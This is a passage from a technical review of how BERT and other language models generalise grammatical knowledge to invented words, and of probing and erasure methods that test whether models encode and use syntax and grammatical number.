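There is good reason to doubt that this bias affects the detector. Thrush and colleagues found it in verbs that BERT had seen in one sentence, whereas the detector's test verbs, such as "listen" and "worry", were familiar from pretraining, where BERT must have seen "listen to" many thousands of times. If the bias matters at all, it should matter most for rarer verbs, so the detector should miss "\*specialized environmental litigation" more often than "\*listened the radio". The published scores are not broken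 down by verb, so they cannot be used to test this prediction.

However, more exposure may not remove the bias as quickly as expected. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, trained next-word models on 26 million words of conversation between children and adults. The models learned to prefer "Tommy made Mary laugh" to "\*Tommy laughed Mary". One theory is that children learn this by noticing that adults say "made her laugh" even though "laughed her" would be shorter.

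To test the theory, the researchers deleted all 99 sentences in which someone or something made somebody "laugh", and trained new models on what remained. For comparison, they trained other models with 99 other uses of "laugh" deleted. They did the same for "go", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". According to the theory, "\*Tommy laughed Mary" should become more probable when the training text has no phrases like "made her laugh". For most of the verbs, sentences of this kind became less probable.

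Seeing "made her laugh" apparently made the models more likely to accept an object after "laugh". Wang and colleagues think the models learned this from verbs like "boil", which occur both in "got the water to boil" and in "boiled the water". When the researchers deleted the "made her laugh" construction for every verb, the effect switched to the direction the theory predicts, though weakly. If BERT learns in the same way, some sentences with intransitive verbs would strengthen its expectation of an object instead of weakening it. But BERT's pretraining text is more than a hundred times larger, and nobody has run this experiment on a masked model.

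### Verbs and nouns that never met

Thrush and colleagues also tested which nouns BERT expects as the object of a new verb. They invented six verbs and six nouns and divided them into two groups, each with three verbs and three nouns. BERT saw each verb with two of the nouns in its group, in sentences such as "The ___ daxed the blicket". The table shows one group (the words other than "dax" and "blicket" are illustrative).

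| | blicket | toma | fep |
|---|---|---|---|
| dax | taught | taught | never taught |
| pilk | taught | never taught | taught |
| gip | never taught | taught | taught |

The other group had the same design, so there were 12 teaching sentences in all. The sentences don't mention the groups, so a learner can discover the groups only by noticing that "dax" and "pilk" share "blicket", and that "pilk" and "gip" share "fep".

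BERT's surprisal at the verb was lowest for the 12 pairs it had seen, and lower for the six missing pairs within a group, such as "daxed the fep", than for the 18 pairs that crossed groups. These differences were statistically significant over 200 runs. BERT had seen neither kind of missing pair, so it cannot have memorised them.

BERT could do this without storing the groups as categories. Since "dax" and "pilk" both occur with "blicket", training pushes their vectors in similar directions, so contexts that suit one will also suit the other to some extent, as the exemplar account predicts. All the sentences had the same structure, so the test does not show whether BERT would extend the preferences to another pattern, such as the passive.

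### Invented nouns with "give"

Extending a preference to another sentence pattern requires identifying the role of each noun. In "I gave the ball to the dog", the ball is the theme (the thing given) and the dog is the recipient. "I gave the dog the ball" and "The dog was given the ball" put the nouns in different positions but keep their roles.

Petty, Wilson and Frank (2022), in *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?*, point out that these passives could mislead a learner. In most English passives, the theme becomes the subject, as in "The ball was thrown". A learner who applied this to "I gave the dog the ball" would produce "\*The ball was given the dog".

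To see whether BERT makes this mistake, they took sentences with such verbs from the *Wall Street Journal*, hid the theme and the recipient, and measured how strongly BERT expected a living thing at each blank:

animacy = log [ Σ P(animate nouns) / Σ P(inanimate nouns) ]

The sums run over two lists of common nouns, one for living things, such as "teacher" and "dog", and one for objects, such as "apple" and "chair". The score is positive when BERT predicts a living thing. The average score was positive for recipients and negative for themes in both dative patterns, whether active or passive. BERT had therefore learned where each role goes in all four structures, but it could have learned each structure separately.

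Petty and colleagues then taught BERT two invented nouns, "thax" as a theme and "ricket" as a recipient. They adapted the method that Kim and Smolensky had used for parts of speech, freezing everything except the vectors of the two new words. One version of BERT saw only four sentences:

- I gave the ricket a box.
- I gave a ricket the camera.
- I gave the teacher a thax.
- I gave a student the thax.

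The test was whether BERT gave "thax" a higher probability than "ricket" in blanks for themes, and the reverse in blanks for recipients. BERT was right every time in all four structures with "give", including passives and the pattern with "to". When it learned the nouns from the pattern with "to" instead, its lowest score was 95%.

The results varied more when the verb changed. The next table shows how RoBERTa did in active sentences after learning the nouns from sentences like the four above.

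| Verb in the test | "thax" in "… the teacher a ___" | "thax" in "… a ___ to the teacher" | "ricket" in either pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| give | 85.0% | 100.0% | 100% |
| teach | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99–100% |
| send | 77.5% | 91.3% | 99–100% |
| tell | 78.5% | 23.8% | 99–100% |

RoBERTa scored almost perfectly on "ricket" with "tell" in the "to" pattern, but it mostly preferred "ricket" at both blanks, so the score is weak evidence that it understood the roles. In the *Wall Street Journal* sentences, "tell" almost never occurs in the "to" pattern, while "send" occurs in it more often than in the other pattern. Petty and colleagues could not count these patterns in RoBERTa's own training text, but the two weak spots are consistent with RoBERTa learning the patterns verb by verb.

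They suggest that training moves "ricket" to a part of the vector space suited to recipients of "give", probably among words for people and animals. "Ricket" will then fit any structure that calls for such words, even if BERT stores its preferences for each structure separately, without linking them.

### Three kinds of knowledge

The same researchers, Wilson, Petty and Frank, investigated this concern in a new experiment. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about where words can occur. It defines a context as the sequence of words around a blank.

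| | What the speaker knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | How probable one word is in one context | "Ball" is likely in "the kid hit the ___" |
| Type 1 | That any word that can occur in one particular context can also occur in another | Any noun that fits "the kid hit the ___" also fits "the ___ was hit by the kid" |
| Type 2 | That this holds for every pair of contexts that are related in a certain way | For any verb, the nouns that fit as its object in the active fit as its subject in the passive |

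Type 2 knowledge applies to verbs regardless of their meaning. The object of "bother" has to be someone who can feel bothered, while the object of "hit" can be a ball, but both verbs form the passive in the same way. A speaker who knows this can form the passive of a verb heard for the first time. In the terms used for agreement, Type 2 knowledge is a rule. An ordinary test cannot detect it, because a model that has read enough active and passive sentences with "hit" will behave as if it knew the rule.

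### "Spray", "load" and 78 sentence structures

For Type 1 knowledge, Wilson and colleagues used the verbs "spray" and "load", which also allow two patterns. They taught BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller copy of BERT) the nouns "thax" for the material and "gorx" for the place where it ends up.

| Taught pattern | Sentence with "thax" | Sentence with "gorx" |
|---|---|---|
| Material as object | I sprayed the thax onto the door | I sprayed the paint onto the gorx |
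| Place as object | I sprayed the door with the thax | I sprayed the gorx with the paint |

Each model was trained on 12 sentences with one of the verbs in one of the patterns, and only the two new vectors could change. The test covered 78 structures, including passives, questions and clefts, such as "It was the thax that the gorx was sprayed with". It also included six similar verbs, among them "rub", "stock" and "stuff", for a total of 5,616 sentences. The researchers counted a model's answer for a role only if the model had learned that role correctly in the taught structure, so the scores measure generalisation rather than initial learning.

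BERT chose the right noun 89.2% of the time, DistilBERT 82.6% and RoBERTa 81.0%, against 50% for guessing. The researchers decided when to stop training by testing the models on the taught sentences together with some in the other pattern, in the passive and with the other verb. The models never trained on these extra sentences, but using them to decide when to stop helped the scores a little by favouring versions that generalised well.

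Changing the order of the two nouns lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.5% to 85.8%. The passive alone did not lower accuracy. BERT scored 93.9% on passives and 93.2% on sentences with neither a passive nor a noun moved to the front. It scored 88.8% on questions and clefts, which move a noun to the front, and 87.0% when these were combined with the passive. These more complicated structures are presumably also rarer in the pretraining text.

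To find out how the models did so well, Wilson and colleagues looked at the vectors of the new nouns. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

BERT's word vectors all lean in a few shared directions, which makes unrelated words look alike, so the three strongest directions were removed before the comparison. "Thax" was closer to mass nouns, which name substances, such as "paint", and "gorx" was closer to count nouns, such as "door". This was true whichever of the two verbs the model was trained on.

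The new words were then predicted much like the known words they resembled. In sentences with several blanks, such as "The ___ with the ___ was sprayed with the ___", the probabilities of "thax" and "gorx" correlated with those the original model had given to the known nouns (0.77 for BERT). BERT had already learned in pretraining that "paint" fits as the material in many sentences with "spray", so once "thax" resembled "paint", it fitted there too. The models could therefore pass the test without relating active sentences to passive ones. The exemplar account explains this Type 1 behaviour well.

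### An invented verb with odd preferences

A test of Type 2 knowledge has to use a new word whose behavior can't be copied from known words. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary video game in which players can "blork" only mushrooms, clocks and starfish. Someone who has heard "I just blorked the mushroom!" will also expect "The mushroom was just blorked!", although no English verb applies to just these three things.

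They taught the models "blorked" using eight sentence templates similar to "The ___ has always blorked the ___". Six nouns served as subjects and six as objects, which gives 36 pairs and 8 × 36 = 288 sentences. For each model, they chose nouns that it had no clear tendency to place before or after the verb, so that "blork" would not resemble any verb it had already learned.

When the researchers changed only the vector of "blorked", the models failed to learn even the taught sentences, so the researchers let all the weights change. Another risk was then that a model could treat "blork" as another "drink" by changing its representations of the six subjects to resemble living things and of the six objects to resemble liquids. This would ruin its knowledge of the twelve nouns.

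To prevent this, they added a penalty to the training error. At each step, the program also ran the model on 100 ordinary sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of books, and measured how far its predictions had moved from those of the original model:

error = error on the "blork" sentences + 2.5 × Σ D(P<sub>new</sub>, P<sub>old</sub>)

D(P<sub>new</sub>, P<sub>old</sub>) = Σ<sub>v</sub> P<sub>new</sub>(*v*) log [P<sub>new</sub>(*v*) / P<sub>old</sub>(*v*)]

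The first sum runs over all positions in the 100 sentences and the second over the vocabulary. D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical. Suppose the vocabulary had only two words, and the original model gave "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "stone" 0.2. If training changed these to 0.6 and 0.4, D would be about 0.10.

With the penalty, the average divergence was between 0.58 and 1.12 for every model except RoBERTa, compared with 5.29 to 14.6 without it. For comparison, the divergence between BERT and DistilBERT, which was trained to imitate BERT, is 0.9. RoBERTa's predictions still changed a lot (a divergence of 5.53), so its results are harder to interpret.

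### Following word order instead of roles

For each of the 12 nouns, the researchers checked whether it was more probable at the right blank than at the wrong one in the same sentence. Common nouns have no advantage because each noun is compared only with itself. The table groups the test sentences by voice and by whether the noun for whoever blorks comes first. In the examples, the king blorks the clock. The last row gives the range over five other copies of BERT that other researchers had pretrained from different random starting weights.

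| | Taught structure | Active, king first: "The king blorked the clock" | Active, clock first: "Which clock has the king blorked?" | Passive, king first: "Which king was the clock blorked by?" | Passive, clock first: "The clock was blorked by the king" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.1% | 75.5% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 55.7% |
| RoBERTa | 79.2% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 44.8% | 39.5% |
| DistilBERT | 88.9% | 74.8% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 39.9% |
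| Five other BERTs | 76–85% | 64–80% | 50–65% | 41–53% | 21–44% |

The models did fairly well on active sentences in the taught order, scoring 64 to 80%. These sentences included other tenses, negatives and yes-no questions, so the models generalised beyond the exact frame they had seen. On passives with the reversed order, they scored 21 to 56%, and all but one of the eight scores were below chance.

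Wilson and colleagues conclude that the models followed a template based on word order, in which the first noun blorks and the second noun, after the verb, gets blorked. In "The clock was blorked by the king", this template reverses the roles, which would produce scores below 50%. In "Which clock has the king blorked?" both nouns come before the verb, so the template does not apply and scores should be near chance.

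The template fits the pattern of the scores, but not their size. A model that followed it strictly would score far below 40% on simple passives, and only one copy of BERT, at 21%, comes close to that. Wilson and colleagues also describe a BERT model that scored 35% on the subject nouns and 65% on the object nouns in passives. About 65% of the nouns in each group were therefore more probable as the first noun of the passive, whichever role BERT had learned for them. This model seems to have failed to distinguish the two roles in passives, rather than reversing them.

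The training method may also have made generalisation harder. During fine-tuning, the program hid the verb as well as the two nouns, because this gave the best results. The model had to predict the nouns without seeing "blorked", so it may have linked them partly to the frame "The ___ has always ___ the ___" instead of to the verb. It would then have learned little about the verb that it could apply to a passive sentence.

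Wilcox and colleagues had some success with LSTMs, using 56 verbs that the networks had seen only in the active. They tested whether the networks accepted these verbs in passives such as "The doctor was cured yesterday". The plain LSTM was above chance for verbs in five of eight frequency groups, but in only one of eight when several adverbs separated "was" from the verb. These results need not contradict the failure above, because the test measures only whether a network accepts a verb in the passive, not whether it knows which noun plays which role. A network can pass by treating a new verb like the familiar verbs it resembles, which is the shortcut that "blork" was meant to block.

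### Objections and replies

A reviewer questioned whether the "blork" test was fair, because hearing that kings blork clocks does not imply that clocks never blork kings. Verbs such as "meet" and "like" allow the same nouns on either side, so a careful learner might have no preference in new structures. Wilson and colleagues reply that almost all their models had clear preferences in both simple actives and simple passives, so it is reasonable to ask whether those preferences were correct.

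Another objection is that some English verbs resist the passive. Speakers don't say "\*Five dollars are cost by five tickets", and Leong and Linzen's study of the passive focuses on 18 verbs that linguists have described this way. A model that has seen "blork" only in the active might treat it as one of these verbs, in which case the passive test has no correct answer. To check, Wilson and colleagues gave the original models passives with "have" and "cost". The models assigned the roles with "have" as if it allowed the passive, but with "cost" they followed the word order, as they did with "blork". The researchers concede that their passive results are inconclusive.

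They answer that questions and clefts avoid this problem, since even "cost" allows "It was five dollars that five tickets cost". The models scored close to chance on these sentences too. This is their best argument. A careful learner without preferences would also score near 50%, but it would have no preferences in "The king blorked the clock" either. The models did have preferences there and mostly lost them in "Which clock has the king blorked?", so they failed to connect the two sentences.

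The lack of human data is harder to answer. Wilson and colleagues know of no study that shows people generalising in this way, and they rely on the video game example instead. People would very plausibly understand "The mushroom was just blorked!" But the models had to learn arbitrary lists of nouns, and people might do worse on such lists too, as they did when they chose verb forms in nonsense sentences. Without human scores, it is unclear how far 54% on a question is below human performance.

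The experiment is therefore evidence against the rule account for one rule in models of BERT's generation, and it is strongest for questions and clefts. Type 2 knowledge could also depend on the kind of model. Wilson and colleagues note that their finding conflicts with a 2022 study by Mueller and others, in which large pretrained models that turn one text into another generalised by sentence structure rather than word order.

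### Newer and larger models

No published study seems to have repeated the "blork" experiment on a newer or larger model. Several recent studies are similar, but most use next-word models and none tests the passive of a verb with arbitrary preferences.

*The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) may help explain why the nouns were so much easier than the verb. It reports that when RoBERTa and GPT-2 models were trained on altered text, shuffling the word order harmed verb learning more than replacing words did, while replacing words was more harmful to noun learning. Models can apparently learn a noun like "thax" from the words that appear near it, but they depend more on sentence structure to learn a verb.

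Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, also studied the dative alternation, using small next-word models trained on about four million words of speech to children. They note that Thrush and colleagues hid all the nouns and so could not see how nouns affect what BERT learns about the verb. They therefore taught their models "pilked" in one complete sentence, such as "Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants", and measured the verb's probability in natural sentences of the other pattern.

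They varied each noun's length and whether it was a pronoun, animate, definite, or mentioned in the previous sentence, which gave 756 combinations for each pattern. How readily the models extended the verb depended on the order of the two nouns and on how prominent each was in the conversation. The noun directly after the verb mattered more. A single example of a verb in one pattern can therefore encourage or discourage its use in the other, depending on the rest of the sentence.

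The same models were also tested on 26 real verbs that had occurred in only one dative pattern in their training text. They accepted the unseen pattern more readily for the 12 verbs that allow both patterns in adult English than for the 14 that do not. They must have used something other than how often each verb occurred in each pattern, perhaps the verb's similarity to other verbs.

Even much larger models have difficulty using what they know about a new verb. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* took models that could sort invented verbs into verbs of giving and verbs of moving something, and had them choose between two sentences, such as "Sarah brulmed the document to her sister" and "Sarah brulmed her sister the document". English verbs like "sell" allow both patterns, but verbs like "drag" allow only the first. The table shows how often the models chose the second pattern.

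| Model | Known verbs of giving | Known verbs of moving | Invented verbs of giving | Invented verbs of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.5% | 15.0% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.5% | 27.5% | 35.0% | 32.5% |

The two OpenAI models kept the distinction for invented verbs, though GPT-5.4 made it less sharply than for known ones. Llama hardly made the distinction. Each pair appeared in both orders, and DeepSeek's scores are what a model would get by always picking the option in the same position. The researchers conclude that the models recognise the class of a new verb but mostly do not use it to rule out a pattern. They had no human answers for these invented verbs, and took the expected pattern from earlier studies of children's speech and of written text.

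## Looking for grammatical structure inside the model

BERT's predictions show what it does with a new word, but not why. If it fails to connect "The king blorked the clock" with "Which clock has the king blorked?", it may have no general representation of subjects and objects, or it may have one and not apply it to the new verb. To find out, researchers test whether the vectors inside the network contain grammatical information and whether BERT uses that information when it fills a blank. BERT does not always use the information its vectors contain. The BERT models that Wei and colleagues retrained often chose the wrong verb form even when a probe could read the verb's number from the vectors.

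### Parse trees as distances

Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." "Store" comes just before "was", but the chef is the one out of food. In the tree, "was" links to "chef", "chef" to "ran", "ran" to "to", and "to" to "store", so "chef" is one link away from "was" and "store" is four.

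Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between BERT's vectors match these distances in the tree. Vectors also carry meaning and much else, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix *B*, which can pick out the part that encodes grammar:

distance(*i*, *j*) = (*B*(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>))<sup>T</sup> (*B*(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>))

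Here *h*<sub>i</sub> and *h*<sub>j</sub> are the vectors of two words at one layer. The formula subtracts one from the other, multiplies the result by *B*, squares each number and adds up the squares. The next table shows invented positions that would fit the example perfectly.

| Word | Position after multiplying by *B* | Distance from "was" |
|---|---|---|
| was | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| chef | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
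| ran | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| to | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 |
| store | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |

Each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, so the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them.

Hewitt and Manning trained the probe *B* on newspaper sentences with hand-made trees, without changing BERT. For each test sentence, a program then chose the links that joined all the words with the smallest total distance. With vectors from BERT-large's 15th layer, 82.5% of the links were correct. Linking every word to the next one got 48.9% right, and a probe trained in the same way on a network with random weights got 59.8%. *B* needed only 64 to 128 of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions, so the tree takes up a small part of the space.

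This result shows only that grammatical structure is present in the model in a form that this kind of probe can extract. The blog post adds an informal test of agreement, using sentences with plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe still placed the subject and verb close together, even when the researchers gave the verb the wrong number, so matching number cannot explain the closeness. However, the post shows only a few sentences, and the probe got some of the other links between words wrong.

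### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe might score well just by memorising which words in its training set are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. "Dog" might always have label 17 and "run" label 3. These labels follow no pattern, so a probe can only memorise them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

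selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

They tested this on ELMo, not BERT. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | with a hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Which word each word depends on | bilinear (the linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
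| Which word each word depends on | with a hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The larger part-of-speech probe learned nonsense labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Reducing the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real and nonsense labels, to 16.6 percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels.

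*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks, which use random labels, are a poor comparison. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so a learner can do no better than memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how compactly it can encode the labels given the vectors. Control tasks are still used, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the standard baseline.

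A probe that relies on memorising words fails on words that were not in its own training set. Testing it on such words is therefore another way to answer the objection, and is more directly relevant to unseen combinations.

### Probes on nonsense

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem. They took sentences with known syntax trees and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pronounceable made-up words that had the right English endings. A probe that extracts only grammar should do equally well on both versions, because the trees are identical.

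All the probes did worse on the nonsense sentences. With a probe that learns to pick the right links directly, the scores of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 fell by 15.4 points on average, though BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that looks at each word without its context. The structural probe's score is the correlation between predicted and true distances. One baseline for it ignores the words and returns a typical tree for the sentence's length. BERT's lead over that baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell slightly below the baseline that links each word to the next.

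Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that such probes rely partly on meaning, but they draw no conclusion about BERT itself. The probes were trained on meaningful sentences, so they may have learned to use clues from meaning even where the vectors contained enough grammatical information to do without them. The tokenizer may also have affected the results, since it splits made-up words into pieces that BERT has rarely seen together.

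They also argue that links without direction or label are a very simplified version of syntax. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, and some are much more common than others. With directions and 36 possible labels, such as "subject" or "object", there are over a billion trees.

*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) uses a probe that predicts the directions and labels of dependencies. The paper replaces content words with other real words that occur elsewhere in the collection in the same grammatical context. This avoids sentences such as "It stays the shuttle", from the nonce sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, which gives an object to a verb that takes none. Annotators judged 78% of the new English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% of those made by the older method. Some of the mistakes models make on the older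 sentences may therefore come from faulty test sentences.

The table gives the percentage of English words for which the probe found both the right link and the right label.

| Model | Type | Real sentences | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | masked | 67.9 | 63.8 |
| RoBERTa | masked | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| mGPT | next-word | 52.2 | 45.7 |
| GPT-2 | next-word | 47.1 | 42.5 |

In Arabic, French, German and Russian, multilingual BERT lost between 3.1 and 8.3 points. Probes on copies of the network with random weights did far worse, so the structure comes from pretraining. Next-word models generally lost more, probably because their vector for each word contains no information about later words.

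This is the best evidence that BERT's vectors contain grammatical structure for combinations that almost certainly never occurred in pretraining, though Arps and colleagues did not check the pretraining text. It shows only that the structure is present, not that BERT uses it. The results could also partly reflect knowledge of individual words. A noun that replaces an object has occurred as an object elsewhere, so a network that remembered each word's usual role would get many labels right. This may partly explain why the scores fell so much less than on Jabberwocky sentences, whose invented words the model has never seen, although the two studies used different probes and models.

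### The same noun as subject and as object

In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) separated a word's usual role from its actual one by using sentences in which the two conflict. For example, a reader can tell who did the chopping in "The chef chopped the onion" from the words alone, but needs word order to tell in "The onion chopped the chef".

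Researchers trained a small probe at each layer of BERT-base to tell subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind from ordinary sentences. They then took real sentences and swapped the subject with the object when both were singular or both plural, so each noun appeared once in each role in sentences made up of the same words. In the higher layers, the probe classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy. A probe that had memorised "chef" as a subject would have got one version wrong, so this design addresses the memorisation objection without a control task.

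For nouns in unusual roles, the early layers mostly reflected the word's usual role, and the correct role became detectable only gradually over the first half of the network. Averaging over all sentences hides this because most nouns occur in their usual roles, which the probe identifies correctly from the earliest layers.

The researchers also shuffled words by up to two places and trained new probes on the resulting sentences. These probes did no better than chance on nouns in unusual roles, so the approximate order of the nouns is not enough to identify their roles.

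The study shows that a noun's role as subject or object is present in the vectors for improbable combinations of familiar words. But English subjects nearly always come before the verb and objects after it, so the probe may have detected the noun's position relative to the verb instead of its role. That would fit the word-order template that Wilson and colleagues proposed to explain BERT's failures with "blork".

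### BERT's own guesses, layer by layer

Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, studied BERT-base without training a probe. They hid each of the 55,590 tokens in a collection of web reviews, one at a time. For each hidden token, they fed the vector at the blank from each layer directly into BERT's output layer to get that layer's guess at the word. They checked whether each guess was the original word and whether it had the same part of speech.

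To find out where in the network each ability develops, they averaged the layers, weighting each by how much it improved accuracy over the layer before:

expected layer = Σ *ℓ* × gain(*ℓ*) / Σ gain(*ℓ*)

If accuracy rose by 0.3 at layer 2 and by 0.1 at layer 6 (invented figures), the expected layer would be (2 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 3. The actual expected layer was 3.68 for the right part of speech and 5.22 for the exact word. The gap was wider for nouns alone, at 3.98 against 7.53.

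In "they fixed my ___ doors", where the original word was "garage", BERT's third layer mostly predicted general adjectives such as "own" and "new". The last layer predicted "car", "garage" and "front". BERT seems to identify the kind of word that fits before the specific word, at least on average.

Although the guesses come from BERT's own output layer, a guess from layer 4 that gets the part of speech right shows only that the information is present there, not whether later layers depend on it. Aoyama and Schneider also warn that pretraining prepares only the last layer to feed the output layer, so a bad guess from a middle layer does not mean that the information is missing. All the sentences were natural, and the method did not test new word combinations.

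### Erasing number from the vectors

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, cite *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, which shows that under a weak assumption, BERT's vectors contain as much information as the sentence itself. The vectors then contain, in some form, anything a reader could work out from the sentence.

Lasri and colleagues therefore tested for use directly. They erased number from BERT's vectors and observed what happened to agreement in Wikipedia sentences. They trained a linear probe to separate singular from plural, which gives a direction *θ* in the vector space, and removed the part of each vector *r* that lies along it:

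*r*′ = *r* − *θ* (*θ*<sup>T</sup>*r*) / |*θ*|<sup>2</sup>

For example, with *r* = (3, 4) and *θ* = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). They then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the step until no linear probe could recover grammatical number.

Erasing grammatical number from the subject's vector at layer 8 or earlier made BERT worse at choosing the verb form. Erasing it from the masked verb's vector did so only in the last few layers, so the information has evidently moved from the subject to the verb by then. Because the erasures changed BERT's own predictions, they are evidence that BERT uses this information.

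BERT also encodes grammatical number differently for nouns and verbs. Removing the verbs' number direction from the subject's representation did not hurt agreement, and neither did removing the nouns' number direction from the representation at the masked verb position. BERT therefore has to convert the noun encoding into the verb encoding to make a verb agree with its subject.

Lasri and colleagues then blocked self-attention between particular tokens. Accuracy fell by only about 10% when the masked verb could not attend directly to the subject, but by up to 40% when no token could, so most of the information reaches the verb through other words.

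### A check on the erasure method

Erasing can also unintentionally destroy other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, tested this on BERT. They erased parts of speech and dependency relations (such as "subject of") and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

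Repeated erasure, the method that Lasri and colleagues used, removes one direction per category in each round. For the 41 dependency relations, that came to 779 removals, more than the 768 numbers in a BERT-base vector. Mean projection removes only one direction per category in total, the one that runs from the average vector of all the other words to the average vector of that category.

Without any erasure, BERT was right 94.1% of the time. The table gives its accuracy afterwards, in percent.

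| Information erased | Repeated erasure | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine parts of speech (45) | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Coarse parts of speech (12) | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

Repeated erasure of dependency relations and fine parts of speech did less harm than random removal, so this method cannot establish that BERT uses either. With mean projection, erasing the grammatical information did clear harm, while random removal did almost none. LEACE, another recent method, gave a similar result. When the researchers gave the correct labels back to the network, accuracy returned to about 97%. BERT therefore does use information about dependency relations and fine parts of speech.

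However, erasing the coarse parts of speech with mean projection had very uneven effects. Accuracy fell from 88% to 21% on determiners and from 80% to 0% on conjunctions, but did not change on verbs. In these experiments BERT could see the word it had to reproduce, which explains the 94% and probably makes nouns and verbs easy to recover without grammar. Predicting a masked word might depend on part of speech much more.

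This criticism weakens the finding about number less, because number has only two values and each round therefore removes a single direction. Lasri and colleagues' experiment also included a control, in which removing the wrong word class's number direction left BERT's performance intact.

### Turning singular into plural

If BERT uses a direction for number, then moving a vector along it should change the verb in a predictable way. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried this on sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", in which BERT has to choose between "is" and "are". They found up to eight directions *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>, … that carry number and changed the vectors as follows:

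*h*′ = *h* − *α* Σ<sub>j</sub> *λ*<sub>j</sub> *b*<sub>j</sub>

Here *λ*<sub>j</sub> is how far the vector *h* extends along direction *b*<sub>j</sub>. Setting *α* = 1 removes the information about grammatical number. Setting *α* = 2 turns the vector into its mirror image, so a singular subject should look plural.

Changing every vector at layer 8 with *α* = 5 raised BERT's rate of choosing the wrong verb from 8.3% to 84.6%. If BERT had merely lost track of number, it would have been wrong about half the time. Instead, it made the verb agree with the opposite number, which is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that BERT uses the grammatical information it encodes. Earlier interventions had much smaller effects. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) altered information about relative clauses in six sizes of BERT, and according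 to Hao and Linzen, its largest effect was at most 35 percentage points.

Which word's vector carried the subject's number depended on the sentence. When the subject was the only clue to number, changing only its vector in the first six layers reversed the verb's number. In "The author that admires the teachers ___ happy", "admires" also shows that the author is singular, and changing the subject alone had no effect. By the last layer, only the vector at the blank mattered, and changing it lowered accuracy to 7.6%.

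Hao and Linzen repeated the experiment on 25 copies of BERT with different random starting weights and got similar results. The number directions encode little besides grammatical number, since changing words other than nouns and verbs along them did not make those words harder to predict. Changes along eight random directions, by comparison, multiplied perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by about 53.

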